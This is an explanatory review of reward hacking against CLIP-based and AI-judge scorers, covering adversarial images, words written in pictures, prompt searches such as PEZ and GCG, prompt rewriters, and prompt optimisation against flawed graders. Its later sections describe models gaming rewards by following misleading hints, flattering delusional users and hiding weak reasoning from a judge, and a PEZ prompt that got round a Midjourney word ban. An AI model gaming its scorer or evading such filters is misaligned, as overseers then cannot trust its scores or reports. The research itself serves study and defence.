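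As a direct test, Freiberger and colleagues moved the image and text vectors towards each other, each by a quarter of the gap, which mostly preserved CLIP's normal accuracy. The gradient image that had beaten 99.92% of photographs now beat 3.2%. That figure overstates the improvement, because the image had been fitted to the old scorer. When they searched again with the shifted vectors, the new image beat 63.2%. The gap therefore seems to make the problem worse, but narrowing it leaves much of the weakness in place, and the adding-up of small pixel changes doesn't depend on a gap.

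Newer work supports a link between the modality gap and fragile scores. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training leaves the gap open. The encoders start with images and texts in two tight, separate clusters, and early training flattens each cluster along the line between them. Later training lines up the pairs in the other directions but does almost nothing to close the distance, because the contrastive loss is already close to zero once each image is nearer to its own text than to any other. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training and captions that leave out most of what an image contains.

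The distance matters because of how errors grow with it. If something disturbs an image vector $x$ by a small amount $n$, its squared distance to a text vector $y$ changes by

$$2\,n\cdot(x-y)+\|n\|^2$$

The first term grows with the distance between $x$ and $y$, so the same disturbance can reorder the matches more when images and texts lie far apart. Chowers and colleagues moved one group of vectors towards the other and found that many models changed their answers less often under disturbance, with no loss of accuracy on undisturbed inputs. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, however, cites two earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training, which reported worse performance in some cases. Chowers and colleagues tested random noise, rounding of the vectors and rephrased captions, which are much milder than the disturbances an optimiser could find by searching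 for the worst case.

Newer scorers don't automatically have a smaller gap, either. Freiberger and colleagues found fooling images for BLIP and for SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP with a different training loss, and these images also outscored real photographs.

### Written words count as the thing they name

An optimiser can also raise the score with visible changes, such as adding words to the picture. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP responds to written words in pictures much as it responds to the things they name (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*; summarised in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*).

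The team looked at which pictures drew the strongest response from individual neurons, the small units inside the image encoder. One neuron responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the team put dollar signs over a picture of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a similar case, in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod.

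CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. On the web, captions for book covers, shop signs and posters often repeat the words in the picture, so a model that learns to read will match more pairs correctly. The training does not teach it that a note saying "iPod" is not an iPod, so writing the word in a picture can raise the picture's similarity to the prompt "iPod".

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how a written word in a picture affects its similarity scores. They used 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and a second version of each photograph with the word covered up. They compared each picture's similarity to the object's name with its similarity to the word on the note.

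OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, the CLIP version that Freiberger and colleagues used for the paintings, gave the object the higher score in 99.2% of photographs when the word on the sticky note was covered. When the word was visible, the object scored higher in 33.9% of them and the word scored higher in the rest. Larger notes had a stronger effect.

Across 99 models of this kind, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. Model size made no clear difference, but the training data did. One model trained on web data that CLIP had filtered scored 71.2% with the notes visible, while a model with the same design, trained on data from the same pool without that filter, scored 88.7%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with CLIP gave the model trained on the filtered data the same weakness. A filter that favours high similarity would keep pictures whose captions appear in the image,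 and a model trained on them gets more practice in treating a written word as the object it names.

A SigLIP model scored 81.4%, much better than OpenAI's original but still well below its own 99.2% on the clean pictures. Half of the large vision-language models tested did worse than the SigLIP model, though GPT-4o, from 2024, chose the object in 96.8% of photographs with the notes visible. LLaVA models, which use OpenAI's vulnerable encoder to process images, improved from 58.4% to 84.9% when the language model behind the encoder grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. A capable language model can evidently make up for some of the encoder's errors, which is a reason to prefer the stronger AI judges to plain CLIP similarity for pictures that contain writing.

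Writing the word "bicycle" in an image may raise the score just as drawing a bicycle does, and it can be easier. At least one image generator trained against a scorer has learned to do this. Averaging the score over slightly shifted or recoloured copies of the image gives little protection because the writing, unlike adversarial pixel changes, survives those alterations.

### The right words in the wrong arrangement

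Some prompts give CLIP too little information to score the correct picture above a wrong one. For example, a picture of a blue bicycle against a red door has the same objects and colours as the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". A search over 100 pictures could easily return the wrong one, even if nobody has manipulated the pixels.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, used more than 50,000 cases to test whether models such as CLIP can tell a correct caption from one with the same words rearranged. Given a picture and two captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", CLIP chose correctly in 63% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. When the wrong caption swapped adjectives, turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door, CLIP chose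 correctly in 62% of cases. When the choice was between the original caption and four scrambled versions, CLIP picked the original in 46% of cases on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, another set of photographs, where guessing gives 20%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute CLIP's insensitivity to word order to the rival captions it saw in training. To match a photograph of a horse in a field, the model has to find its caption among thousands about cars, kitchens and birthday cakes, and the words "horse" and "grass" are enough. A caption with the same words in a different order almost never appears in the same batch, so training gives little reward for getting the order right. The team tested this by shuffling the words in every caption of two standard search tests. Most models did nearly as well as before, so even a good result on those tests is weak evidence of whether a model uses word order.

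They also tried to fix the problem by training CLIP further with rearranged captions and closely similar pictures among the wrong answers. In the resulting model, NegCLIP, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attributes, and from 46% to 86% on the scrambled COCO captions. But the added training included no pictures of what the rearranged captions described.

Four years later, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested in *CompoSET* whether newer encoders had overcome the problem. They started from 80 scenes, each with many objects, and had an image model make one edit at a time, such as changing a tin from red to blue or swapping the colours of two objects. After a human check, this gave 1,776 pairs of pictures, each with a matching pair of captions. On average, only 8% of the pixels differed within a pair. In many earlier tests, about 97% differed, so a model could often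 tell the pictures apart by their backgrounds.

Each case yields four similarities, two for correct matches and two for wrong ones. The model passes if both correct matches score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.7%. All 22 encoders scored below that, though newer ones did better. The original CLIP ViT-B/32 passed 4.4% of cases, NegCLIP passed 7.0%, and the best encoder, a large SigLIP-2 model, passed 13.9%.

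Delisle and Perona interpret below-chance scores on swaps as a sign that the encoders prefer the wrong match, but a simpler explanation would also fit: the model has a fixed preference for certain words. Suppose the caption "a red tin" scores 0.30 with the red tin and 0.29 with the blue one, while "a blue tin" scores 0.27 with the red tin and 0.28 with the blue one. Each caption fits its own picture best, but the case fails because the first caption scores higher than the second on both pictures. Such a preference is enough to push a model below chance, which is 16.7%. Delisle and Perona note one in another test, where CLIP ViT-B/32 recognised "on" as correct 92.2% of the time and "under" only 22.3%.

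An optimiser with a fixed prompt compares pictures, not captions, so it would succeed in the example with the tins. The pass rates therefore overstate the danger for such an optimiser, although the difference of 0.01 in the example is small enough for many other features of a picture to outweigh it.

Comparing two kinds of edit is more informative because the same scoring rule applies to both. When an edit changed one object's colour, the 22 encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of cases. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of them passed 5.8% or less. The encoders can often detect that a picture contains something blue, but rarely which object is blue. DreamLIP, the exception, passed 18.6% of the swaps and was trained on detailed descriptions written by a vision-language model.

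Some of the missing information may be present in the vectors. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in the comparison between images and texts, not inside each encoder. The weakness extends beyond colours and relations. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews studies in which models like CLIP also failed on negation and counting. An optimiser given the prompt "a street with no cars" may therefore raise its score by adding cars.

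Vision-language models that process the picture and the text together sometimes do better. On 200 of Delisle and Perona's cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0%. These models chose between two options instead of returning a similarity, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the encoders'. Stronger models are now available, but replacing CLIP with an AI judge doesn't guarantee that the scorer can tell which object is blue.

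### Turning manipulated pictures grey

An optimiser that exploits small pixel changes may leave traces in how the score responds to simple edits. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Freiberger and colleagues' work to make fooling pictures that look more natural. The method raises a picture's average similarity to a set of texts, keeps the individual scores close together, and penalises pixel values outside a chosen range.

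They report that CLIP similarity rose by an average of 42.7% on the ten painting titles and 27.3% on ImageNet labels. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, they reached an average similarity of about 0.66 across the titles, with the highest, 0.709, for the "Mona Lisa". These scores are well above the 0.54 of Freiberger and colleagues' image and close to the 0.71 that the rough calculation gives for a vector in the middle of the captions.

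Chen and colleagues then converted the pictures to greyscale. Similarity fell by 63.2% on average for the manipulated pictures and by 8.5% for ordinary ones. Drops of that size would lower a typical manipulated picture's score from 0.66 to 0.24 and a typical ordinary picture's from 0.30 to 0.27, so the ordinary picture would then score higher.

The usual conversion to greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with a weighted average, about 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue. If the optimiser has raised red by 10 and lowered green by 5, the grey value changes by only 0.05. Small colour changes in opposite directions therefore almost vanish, while the outline of a real object remains. Chen and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies too heavily on colour. Another possibility is that any edit the optimisation didn't account for, including greyscale conversion, might spoil a finely tuned pattern.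 Cropping or partly covering Freiberger and colleagues' images removes their effect, which favours this broader explanation.

Chen and colleagues built a detector that flags a picture if its score falls far enough when the picture is converted to greyscale. It reached 91% accuracy on manipulated and original pictures from 25 ImageNet classes, after they adjusted its thresholds to the scores. They acknowledge that it may not work for other manipulation methods, especially those that raise the score only slightly.

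A large drop in similarity when a picture is turned grey doesn't prove manipulation if the prompt names a colour, because a picture of a blue dog should match "a blue dog" less well in grey. The test may also miss problems that don't depend on colour, such as words written in the picture or a bicycle leaning the wrong way. An optimiser could also include the grey copy in its score. Chen and colleagues argue that keeping both scores high would make the search harder, but they don't test how much harder.

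## Prompts optimised for CLIP similarity in image generation

An optimiser can also change the words given to an image generator instead of the pixels. Finely tuned pixel patterns are then much harder to produce because the generator has to make the image. But the search can now exploit mistakes that models make about wording.

People run such searches either to find a prompt that would make more pictures like one they have (prompt inversion) or to find a better wording for a short request (prompt rewriting).

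The direct way to invert a picture would be to generate images from every candidate prompt and compare them with the target. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, point out that one common search method would then need at least 512 new images per step. Many searches therefore leave out the generator and look for the prompt $P$ that maximises

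$$\cos\bigl(f(P),\,g(x)\bigr)$$

where $f(P)$ is CLIP's vector for the prompt and $g(x)$ is its vector for the target picture $x$. The hope is that a prompt whose vector lies close to the picture's will also make the generator reproduce the picture, but the search never checks this.

Rewriting does involve the generator. The search looks for the prompt $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{I\sim G(p)}\bigl[s(I,\,p_0)\bigr]$$

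Here $p_0$ is the user's original request, $I$ is a picture that the generator $G$ makes from the new prompt $p$, and $s$ is the score, averaged over several pictures. The score compares the picture with $p_0$. If it compared the picture with $p$ instead, the optimiser could score well by changing the request to something easier to draw.

### How PEZ searches for words

CLIP splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Following the gradient usually moves a vector to a point that doesn't belong to any token. PEZ, the method that Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, gets around this by keeping two versions of the prompt. The "soft" version is a list of vectors that can take any values, and the "hard" version consists of real tokens. The search works as follows:

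1. Pick some random tokens, for example eight, and copy their vectors to make the soft prompt.
2. Replace each soft vector with the nearest token vector to get the hard prompt.
3. Compute the loss, 1 minus the cosine, for the hard prompt, and find its gradient.
4. Use that gradient to adjust the soft prompt.
5. Go back to step 2, and after 3,000 rounds output real tokens.

PEZ's soft prompt lets small adjustments accumulate. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number, the only two tokens are at 0 and 1, and each gradient update adds 0.2. A search that starts at 0 and rounds to the nearest token after every update moves to 0.2 and returns to 0 each time. PEZ's soft prompt moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1.

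Wen and colleagues ran PEZ with one CLIP model, generated pictures from the resulting prompts with Stable Diffusion 2, and used a larger CLIP model to compare those pictures with the targets. With eight tokens, PEZ reached an average similarity of 0.674 on COCO photographs. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds keywords chosen by CLIP, reached 0.690 with about 77 tokens. Similarities between two pictures are generally much higher than those between a picture and a text. PEZ scored higher than CLIP Interrogator on celebrity portraits (0.602 to 0.558) and lower on AI-generated art. The search did not use the larger CLIP model, but that model may share errors with the smaller one.

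Some of the prompts also worked on Midjourney, a commercial image generator that the team couldn't inspect. Midjourney had banned prompts containing "Afghan" because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph, but PEZ found a prompt without that word that reproduced the photograph.

Optimising prompts for CLIP similarity can make them useful, up to a point. More tokens give the optimiser more freedom, and longer prompts always lowered the loss in Wen and colleagues' tests. The generated pictures didn't keep improving, though, and prompts of about 16 tokens scored best when measured with the larger model.

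### Prompts that score higher than the original

Williams and colleagues compared PEZ with several other search methods. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps, scores a random batch from the shortlist and keeps the best one. Random search tries random swaps without a shortlist. AutoDAN builds the prompt from left to right, one token at a time, and can also favour tokens to which GPT-2, a small language model, gives a high probability of coming next.

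The team took 100 human-written Stable Diffusion prompts, generated 10 pictures from each with version 2.1, and used seven methods to invert each picture into a prompt. Five methods searched for prompts with high CLIP similarity to the picture: PEZ, GCG, random search, and AutoDAN with and without GPT-2. Both AutoDAN versions ran for 16 steps, one per token, and the other three searches ran for 3,000. The remaining two methods did not optimise CLIP similarity. BLIP-2 wrote a caption, while PRISM had the vision-language model GPT-4o-mini propose prompts, generated pictures from them, and revised the prompts after a judge compared the pictures with the target.

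All five searches found prompts with higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the prompt that had produced it. The searches also beat BLIP-2 and PRISM on this measure. The team then generated two pictures from each recovered prompt, giving 20 per original prompt, and compared them with the 10 original pictures.

| Prompt from | KID (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Similarity to the original text |
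|---|---|---|---|
| The original author | −0.001 | 209.8 | – |
| PRISM | 0.0385 | 262.0 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 captioner | 0.0489 | 270.1 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 0.0482 | 280.4 | 0.346 |

KID and FID both measure how much two sets of pictures differ, using vectors from a separate image network. FID requires estimating how thousands of numbers vary together, and 10 or 20 pictures are far too few for that. Even the original prompts have an FID of about 210, although the true distance between two sets of pictures from the same prompt is 0. KID is more reliable with small samples and is near 0 for the original prompts. PRISM ranks first on KID, with PEZ and the captioner practically tied.

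The text comparison separates PEZ from the captioner more clearly, but it may be unfair to PEZ. The comparison uses a model trained on ordinary sentences, which may handle strings of odd tokens poorly even when those tokens work well in a generator. PRISM also had an advantage over the CLIP searches, because it could see generated pictures while revising its prompts. BLIP-2 did no searching and saw no generated pictures, so its near tie with PEZ is more informative than PRISM's result.

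The mismatch was clearest with GCG. It was among the best methods at raising CLIP similarity, but its prompts regenerated the pictures less well than PEZ's did, and about as poorly as those from random search. AutoDAN with GPT-2 also reached very high similarity, but its pictures were closer in quality to the captioner's. High-scoring prompts were therefore not always bad, but the score was a poor guide to which prompt was best.

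The searches began with random tokens, so the score and the pictures improved together at first, which isn't reward hacking. With GCG and random search, the pictures barely improved after 25 steps, while CLIP similarity kept rising slowly. This later stretch is reward hacking only under the broad definition, because Williams and colleagues' results don't show the pictures getting worse.

In one example, the original prompt asked for a friendly goblin with a big nose, covered in branches and moss. PRISM's version began "Friendly green goblin face, smiling, tangled branches". PEZ's prompt included "goofy smiling scary creepy" and "orc", along with "mlb" and "nfl", two American sports leagues. Random search's prompt contained "grin grassy goblin" and a lot of gibberish.

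GCG's prompt contained the token "criticalrole". Critical Role is a web series about people playing Dungeons & Dragons, so the token brings in goblins and much else. The same prompt also contained "cohen" and "goog", which have no obvious connection to the picture. AutoDAN with GPT-2 produced something closer to English, "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head", but Williams and colleagues knew of no title called "Magic Treefolk". Treefolk are creatures in the card game Magic: The Gathering, so the phrase may be another compressed reference to fantasy art.

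Later work also found captions hard to beat. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) compared inversion methods on newer generators, using CLIP and DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. With COCO photographs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the search method STEPS scored slightly higher than a BLIP captioner on CLIP similarity between the target and generated images (0.736 to 0.727), but lower on DINO similarity (0.419 to 0.480). With FLUX.1-dev, the captioner scored higher on both measures. A vision-language model that wrote the prompt directly beat both STEPS and the captioner with either generator.

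PROVE builds a prompt out of short claims about parts of the picture and uses CLIP only to filter them. Mallick and colleagues keep a claim even if it scores slightly below the object's name alone, because adding true details often lowers CLIP similarity. They exempt claims about counts and positions from the filter because CLIP similarity measures these poorly. They report that PROVE beats the other methods on both CLIP and DINO. The DINO result is more convincing because CLIP had already helped choose the words in the prompt.

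### Promptist and its capped reward

Rewriting starts with a request that already says what the user wants, so the danger is that the new wording loses it. Promptist, which Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, is a small language model that rewrites requests for Stable Diffusion. It first learned to imitate prompts from Lexica, a site for AI-generated art, and then trained by reinforcement learning on this reward:

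$$R=\bigl[a(I_p)-a(I_{p_0})\bigr]+\min(20c-5.6,\;0)$$

The first part is the gain in predicted aesthetic rating $a$ from the original request's picture to the new one. The second part depends on $c$, the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the original request. It is capped, and because 20 × 0.28 = 5.6, raising the similarity above 0.28 adds no reward. The formula omits a KL penalty that discourages large departures from the model trained in the imitation stage.

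A cap makes sense because ordinary correct pictures score around 0.3. If a picture scores 0.5, CLIP has most likely made an error, and this reward counts any similarity above 0.28 as 0.28. *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a reward that caps PickScore in the same way as CLIP similarity. A cap doesn't help with wrong pictures that score below it, and neither reward caps its aesthetic part.

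The cap also doesn't set a minimum similarity. Below 0.28, a drop of 0.01 in CLIP similarity lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and a rise of 0.2 in the aesthetic rating cancels this out. Losing the whole subject might lower the similarity by 0.1 and the reward by 2 points, more than Promptist's average aesthetic gain. But some details, such as which of two objects is blue, barely affect CLIP similarity, so losing them barely lowers the reward. Style words can easily make up the difference, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the request as input.

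Hao and colleagues report these averages for requests from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts:

| Prompt | Aesthetic rating | CLIP similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Prompt with style words added by people | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Promptist after imitation only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

The aesthetic rating rose by 0.79 and CLIP similarity fell by 0.02, a loss that Hao and colleagues consider acceptable. Most of the change came from training the model to imitate prompts written by people, before either scorer was used as a reward. Reinforcement learning then recovered a little of the similarity. Any loss of fidelity to the user's request therefore can't all be reward hacking, because much of it comes from imitating prompts that are full of style words.

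One typical rewrite kept "the roof is wet from the rain" and added phrases such as "digital painting" and "concept art", although the user hadn't asked for a painting. Hao and colleagues also noticed during training that very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the request was only a word or two, so they varied the maximum length at random.

As a held-out measure, three people compared pictures from the original and rewritten prompts and generally preferred the rewritten ones, so human preference rose along with the aesthetic score. The paper presents this as a judgement of which pictures were more aesthetically pleasing and gives no separate rating for whether they showed what the user had asked for.

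### Prettier pictures that lose the request

*One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss. Each request was broken into simple statements, such as "the picture contains a frog" and "the frog wears a jacket", and a vision-language model checked each statement against the picture without seeing the rewritten prompt. The table gives the percentage of statements that held, from three runs of 200 requests each.

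| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| Promptist | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| TIPO | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| NeuroPrompts | 50.2 | 59.0 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 38.2 | 40.1 |

Images were less accurate with prompts from any of the four rewriters than with the user's own prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Promptist lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 42.1% on requests that involve counting and from 60.3% to 48.3% on descriptions of poses. A CLIP-based reward does little to preserve these kinds of detail. However, Promptist raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.1% on requests about relations between objects, though it lowered accuracy on these requests with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

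A reward that takes account of the prompt isn't enough to prevent the loss. The rewriter in *NeuroPrompts* (2023) was trained on PickScore, which compares the picture with a prompt, and still lost accuracy on both generators.

Measuring CLIP similarity against the rewritten prompt instead of the user's original can hide the damage completely. *VisualPrompter* (2025) compared each picture with the prompt that produced it, on the same benchmark. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Promptist and BeautifulPrompt both scored higher than the original prompts. Yet in Liu and colleagues' test with that generator, BeautifulPrompt's accuracy was more than a third lower than that of the original prompts. Its pictures can match its own prompts well while showing much less of what the user wanted.

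Grades from an AI judge show the same pattern. In *Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade pictures out of 100. On requests from Lexica, Promptist raised the visual quality grade from 80.1 to 85.3 but lowered the accuracy grade from 67.9 to 60.5. PAG, a rewriter from *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) that was trained on the same capped reward, lowered the accuracy grade further, to 57.7.

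Gemini's overall grade for Promptist rose from 72.5 to 85.8, even though the average of its five separate grades hardly changed. A likely reason is that Kim and colleagues generated 16 rewrites for each request and reported the best. Choosing the best of 16 also favours the rewriters on other measures. For example, Promptist's score on one automatic test of accuracy rose from 0.625 to 0.743, but simple paraphrases scored higher still when the best was chosen from 160.

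One request was for astronauts dissecting a Minion, a character from the film *Despicable Me*. PAG's rewrite dropped the astronauts and the Minion and kept only style words, including "hyperdetailed" and "8 k resolution". Although this looks like an obvious hack, it lowered the reward from −0.43 to −3.40, which means that CLIP similarity was at most about 0.11, unless the new picture also had a lower aesthetic rating. PAG had learned a kind of edit that usually raised the reward and applied it to a prompt where it didn't. A search that scored this rewrite before using it would have rejected it.

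There is little human evidence on how much of a user's request is lost when a prompt is rewritten. In *PEO* (2025), ten people ranked images separately for appearance and for match to the prompt, and they strongly preferred PEO, a method that optimises the prompt's vectors, to alternatives that included Promptist. The study compares methods, but it doesn't show how much of the request is lost as a rewriter's score rises.

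### A new search for every request

Promptist and PAG learn in advance how to rewrite prompts. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPO-Diff, which instead runs a new search for each request. Its main version leaves the request unchanged and optimises a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. At each denoising step, the generator makes one prediction using the request and another using the negative prompt, and moves towards the first and away from the second.

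A language model supplies antonyms for the words in the request, and DPO-Diff chooses among them to build a negative prompt. It first mixes the antonyms' vectors in adjustable proportions and uses gradients to find promising mixtures. Backpropagating through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 750 GB of memory, so DPO-Diff backpropagates through only one step and estimates the finished image from there. It then samples complete negative prompts, scores the images they produce, and recombines the best prompts.

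The loss is half the square of the angle, in radians, between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the request. On difficult requests from DiffusionDB, the average loss fell from 0.87 to 0.81, equivalent to the cosine rising from about 0.25 to 0.29. HPSv2, which the search didn't use, rose from 48.8 to 62.4 (rescaled to 100). Requests from COCO and ChatGPT gave similar results. However, HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so its rise is weaker evidence than a rise on an unrelated scorer would be.

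Five human judges compared DPO-Diff with Promptist on 100 especially difficult requests, using a list of the key things each picture should show. DPO-Diff won or tied 79% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1 and 88% with the larger SDXL. The judges did not compare its pictures with those from the original requests in this task, and Promptist is a weak baseline because it mostly adds style. Still, some of the improvement is easy to see. When the request was for luggage in front of a truck, the first picture showed only the truck, and luggage appeared later in the search. DPO-Diff also leaves less room for gaming the score than a method that rewrites prompts freely, because it keeps the user's own words in the prompt.

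Wang and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, replacing words in a request with synonyms to make CLIP similarity as low as possible. On COCO requests, the similarity fell from about 0.32 to 0.20. Human judges counted 44% of these attacks as successful. They rejected cases where the synonyms had changed the meaning, so the share of pictures that no longer matched may have been higher. Even so, a large drop in CLIP similarity may not always mean that a picture has visibly failed.

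Kim and colleagues' method, RATTPO, needs no gradients and works with any scorer. A language model writes eight versions of the request, the generator makes three pictures from each, and the scorer grades them. Another copy of the language model reads a sample of earlier prompts with their scores and writes a hint about what seems to raise the score. The first copy then uses the hint and the best prompts so far to write eight more. After 20 rounds, the program has tried 160 prompts and returns the one with the highest score.

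RATTPO raised the average Promptist reward for Lexica requests from −0.325 to 0.683, while Promptist itself reached 0.591. When RATTPO optimised ImageReward instead, that score rose from 0.05 to 1.13. Both gains were measured with the scorer that guided the search, and Kim and colleagues collected no human ratings. They also used the same starting noise throughout, so part of a winning prompt's score may be luck with the three pictures generated from that noise. Luck can't explain everything, because the best of 160 plain paraphrases reached only 0.372 on Promptist's reward.

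When prompts were optimised for Gemini's overall grade, its separate accuracy grade rose from 67.9 to 75.1. This is more encouraging than the results for Promptist and PAG, but Gemini gave both grades.

RATTPO's hints seem to capture what raises a particular scorer's scores. Hints written for ImageReward barely helped when RATTPO optimised Promptist's reward. The result was 0.579 with those hints, 0.565 without hints and 0.683 with hints written for that reward. General advice about making pictures would probably have carried over better. But the scorers also measure different things, and the results varied a good deal between runs, so this doesn't prove that the hints describe errors in the scorers.

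Liu and colleagues provide a better test of how much of a gain is specific to the scorer. Their prompt rewriter, TARA, identifies which statements in a request the picture fails to satisfy, repairs the prompt, and keeps the new picture only if the judging model gives it a higher score. On that model's scores, TARA beat VisualPrompter, the strongest competing method, by 4.1 points on average. When four other models scored the same pictures, the lead was 2.4 to 3.2 points. Most of the advantage was therefore real, but between a fifth and two fifths of it disappeared when the judge changed.

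### When the generator and the scorer share an encoder

Wen and colleagues chose a CLIP model with the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2 so that the prompts they found would suit the generator. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion also use a CLIP text encoder, and *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) notes the same of such generators in general. Sharing an encoder helps the search, but it can also make the generator and the scorer fail on the same requests.

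CLIP has trouble with word order. If the generator and the scorer share a text encoder that barely distinguishes a prompt from one with two colours swapped, the generator may draw the wrong version and CLIP may still give it a high score. A prompt search guided by CLIP is then unlikely to correct the error. Wang and colleagues mention this weakness in Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder tends to discard spatial relations.

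The overlap between the generator and the scorer is only partial. Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token, while CLIP similarity uses a single vector for the whole text, so the generator may receive details that the score leaves out. Wen and colleagues' results with soft prompts also show that a prompt optimised for CLIP similarity doesn't necessarily work well in the generator, even when both use the same text encoder. When they optimised eight free vectors for CLIP similarity without turning them into real tokens, the pictures from Stable Diffusion reached a similarity of only 0.408 to their targets on LAION images, compared with 0.697 for PEZ.

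It remains unclear how much a shared encoder adds to reward hacking. A clean test would use the same generator and search method with two equally accurate scorers, only one of which shared the generator's encoder. Mallick and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect because its methods differ in both how they search and what they optimise.

Scorers can share an encoder. Promptist's aesthetic predictor and its CLIP similarity use the same image vector, so an error in that vector can affect both parts of the reward. DINO is a more independent check on a prompt search than a scorer built on CLIP. So is a question-answering model, unless it uses CLIP's image encoder, as LLaVA does.

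## Optimised system prompts that exploit a language model's grader

A developer usually gives a chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request. An optimiser can rewrite this prompt to raise the score a grader gives the model's answers, without changing the model's weights. If the grader has a flaw, the new prompt can lead the model to exploit it in every answer. But when a language model does the rewriting, the exploit often appears in the prompt in plain English, so a person can find and delete it.

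### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that uses a second language model to write the instructions. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first holds only a simple starting prompt, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a small batch of tasks and score its answers.
3. Show the prompt, the tasks, the answers and the scores to the second model, and ask it for better instructions.
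4. Run the model with the new instructions on the same batch. If the average score rises, test the new prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

GEPA chooses which prompt to refine next from all those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, because a search that refines only one early favourite can get stuck. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, and prompt B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A has the better average, but GEPA picks B a third of the time because B is best on one of the three tasks.

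In one test, the starting prompt did little more than ask the model to write a follow-up search query. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, such as to search for the whole region if the question was about the region but the first search found the population of a small parish. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by an average of 6 percentage points, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the model. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that later comparisons have been more mixed, with reinforcement learning ahead on some tasks.

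GEPA changes only the prompt, so anything the search learns must be in the prompt's text, where people can read it. Reinforcement learning instead changes billions of weights, which people can't read directly.

### Three rewards with deliberate flaws

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether optimising prompts makes exploits easier to spot. They built three tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward for the optimiser and a true reward that measured what they wanted, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The project began in 2025 at MATS, a research training programme, and an earlier version had "Misalignment" in the title instead of "Reward Hacking".

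In the multiple-choice task, half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as fake grading code that accepts only "D". The proxy rewards the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always requires the correct answer, so a model that follows every hint can't score above 0.5 on it.

In the sycophancy task, simulated users ask about delusional beliefs, for instance that the same black car is watching them at every corner. Notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. For trusting users, the proxy measures how fully the answer agrees with the delusion. For sceptical users, an AI judge grades the answer on five criteria, including empathy and a realistic explanation. The true reward uses those criteria for all users and penalises agreement with the delusion.

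In the word-chain task, the model must connect two words through a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words belongs to a set phrase, as "step" and "game" do in "step up your game". It must then list reasons why each link might be invalid. An AI judge reads the whole response and gives a score of 0 if it judges any link invalid, so the model gains by not mentioning weak links. Half of the true reward is the judge's score for the chain without commentary, and the other half depends on whether the model criticised its own work.

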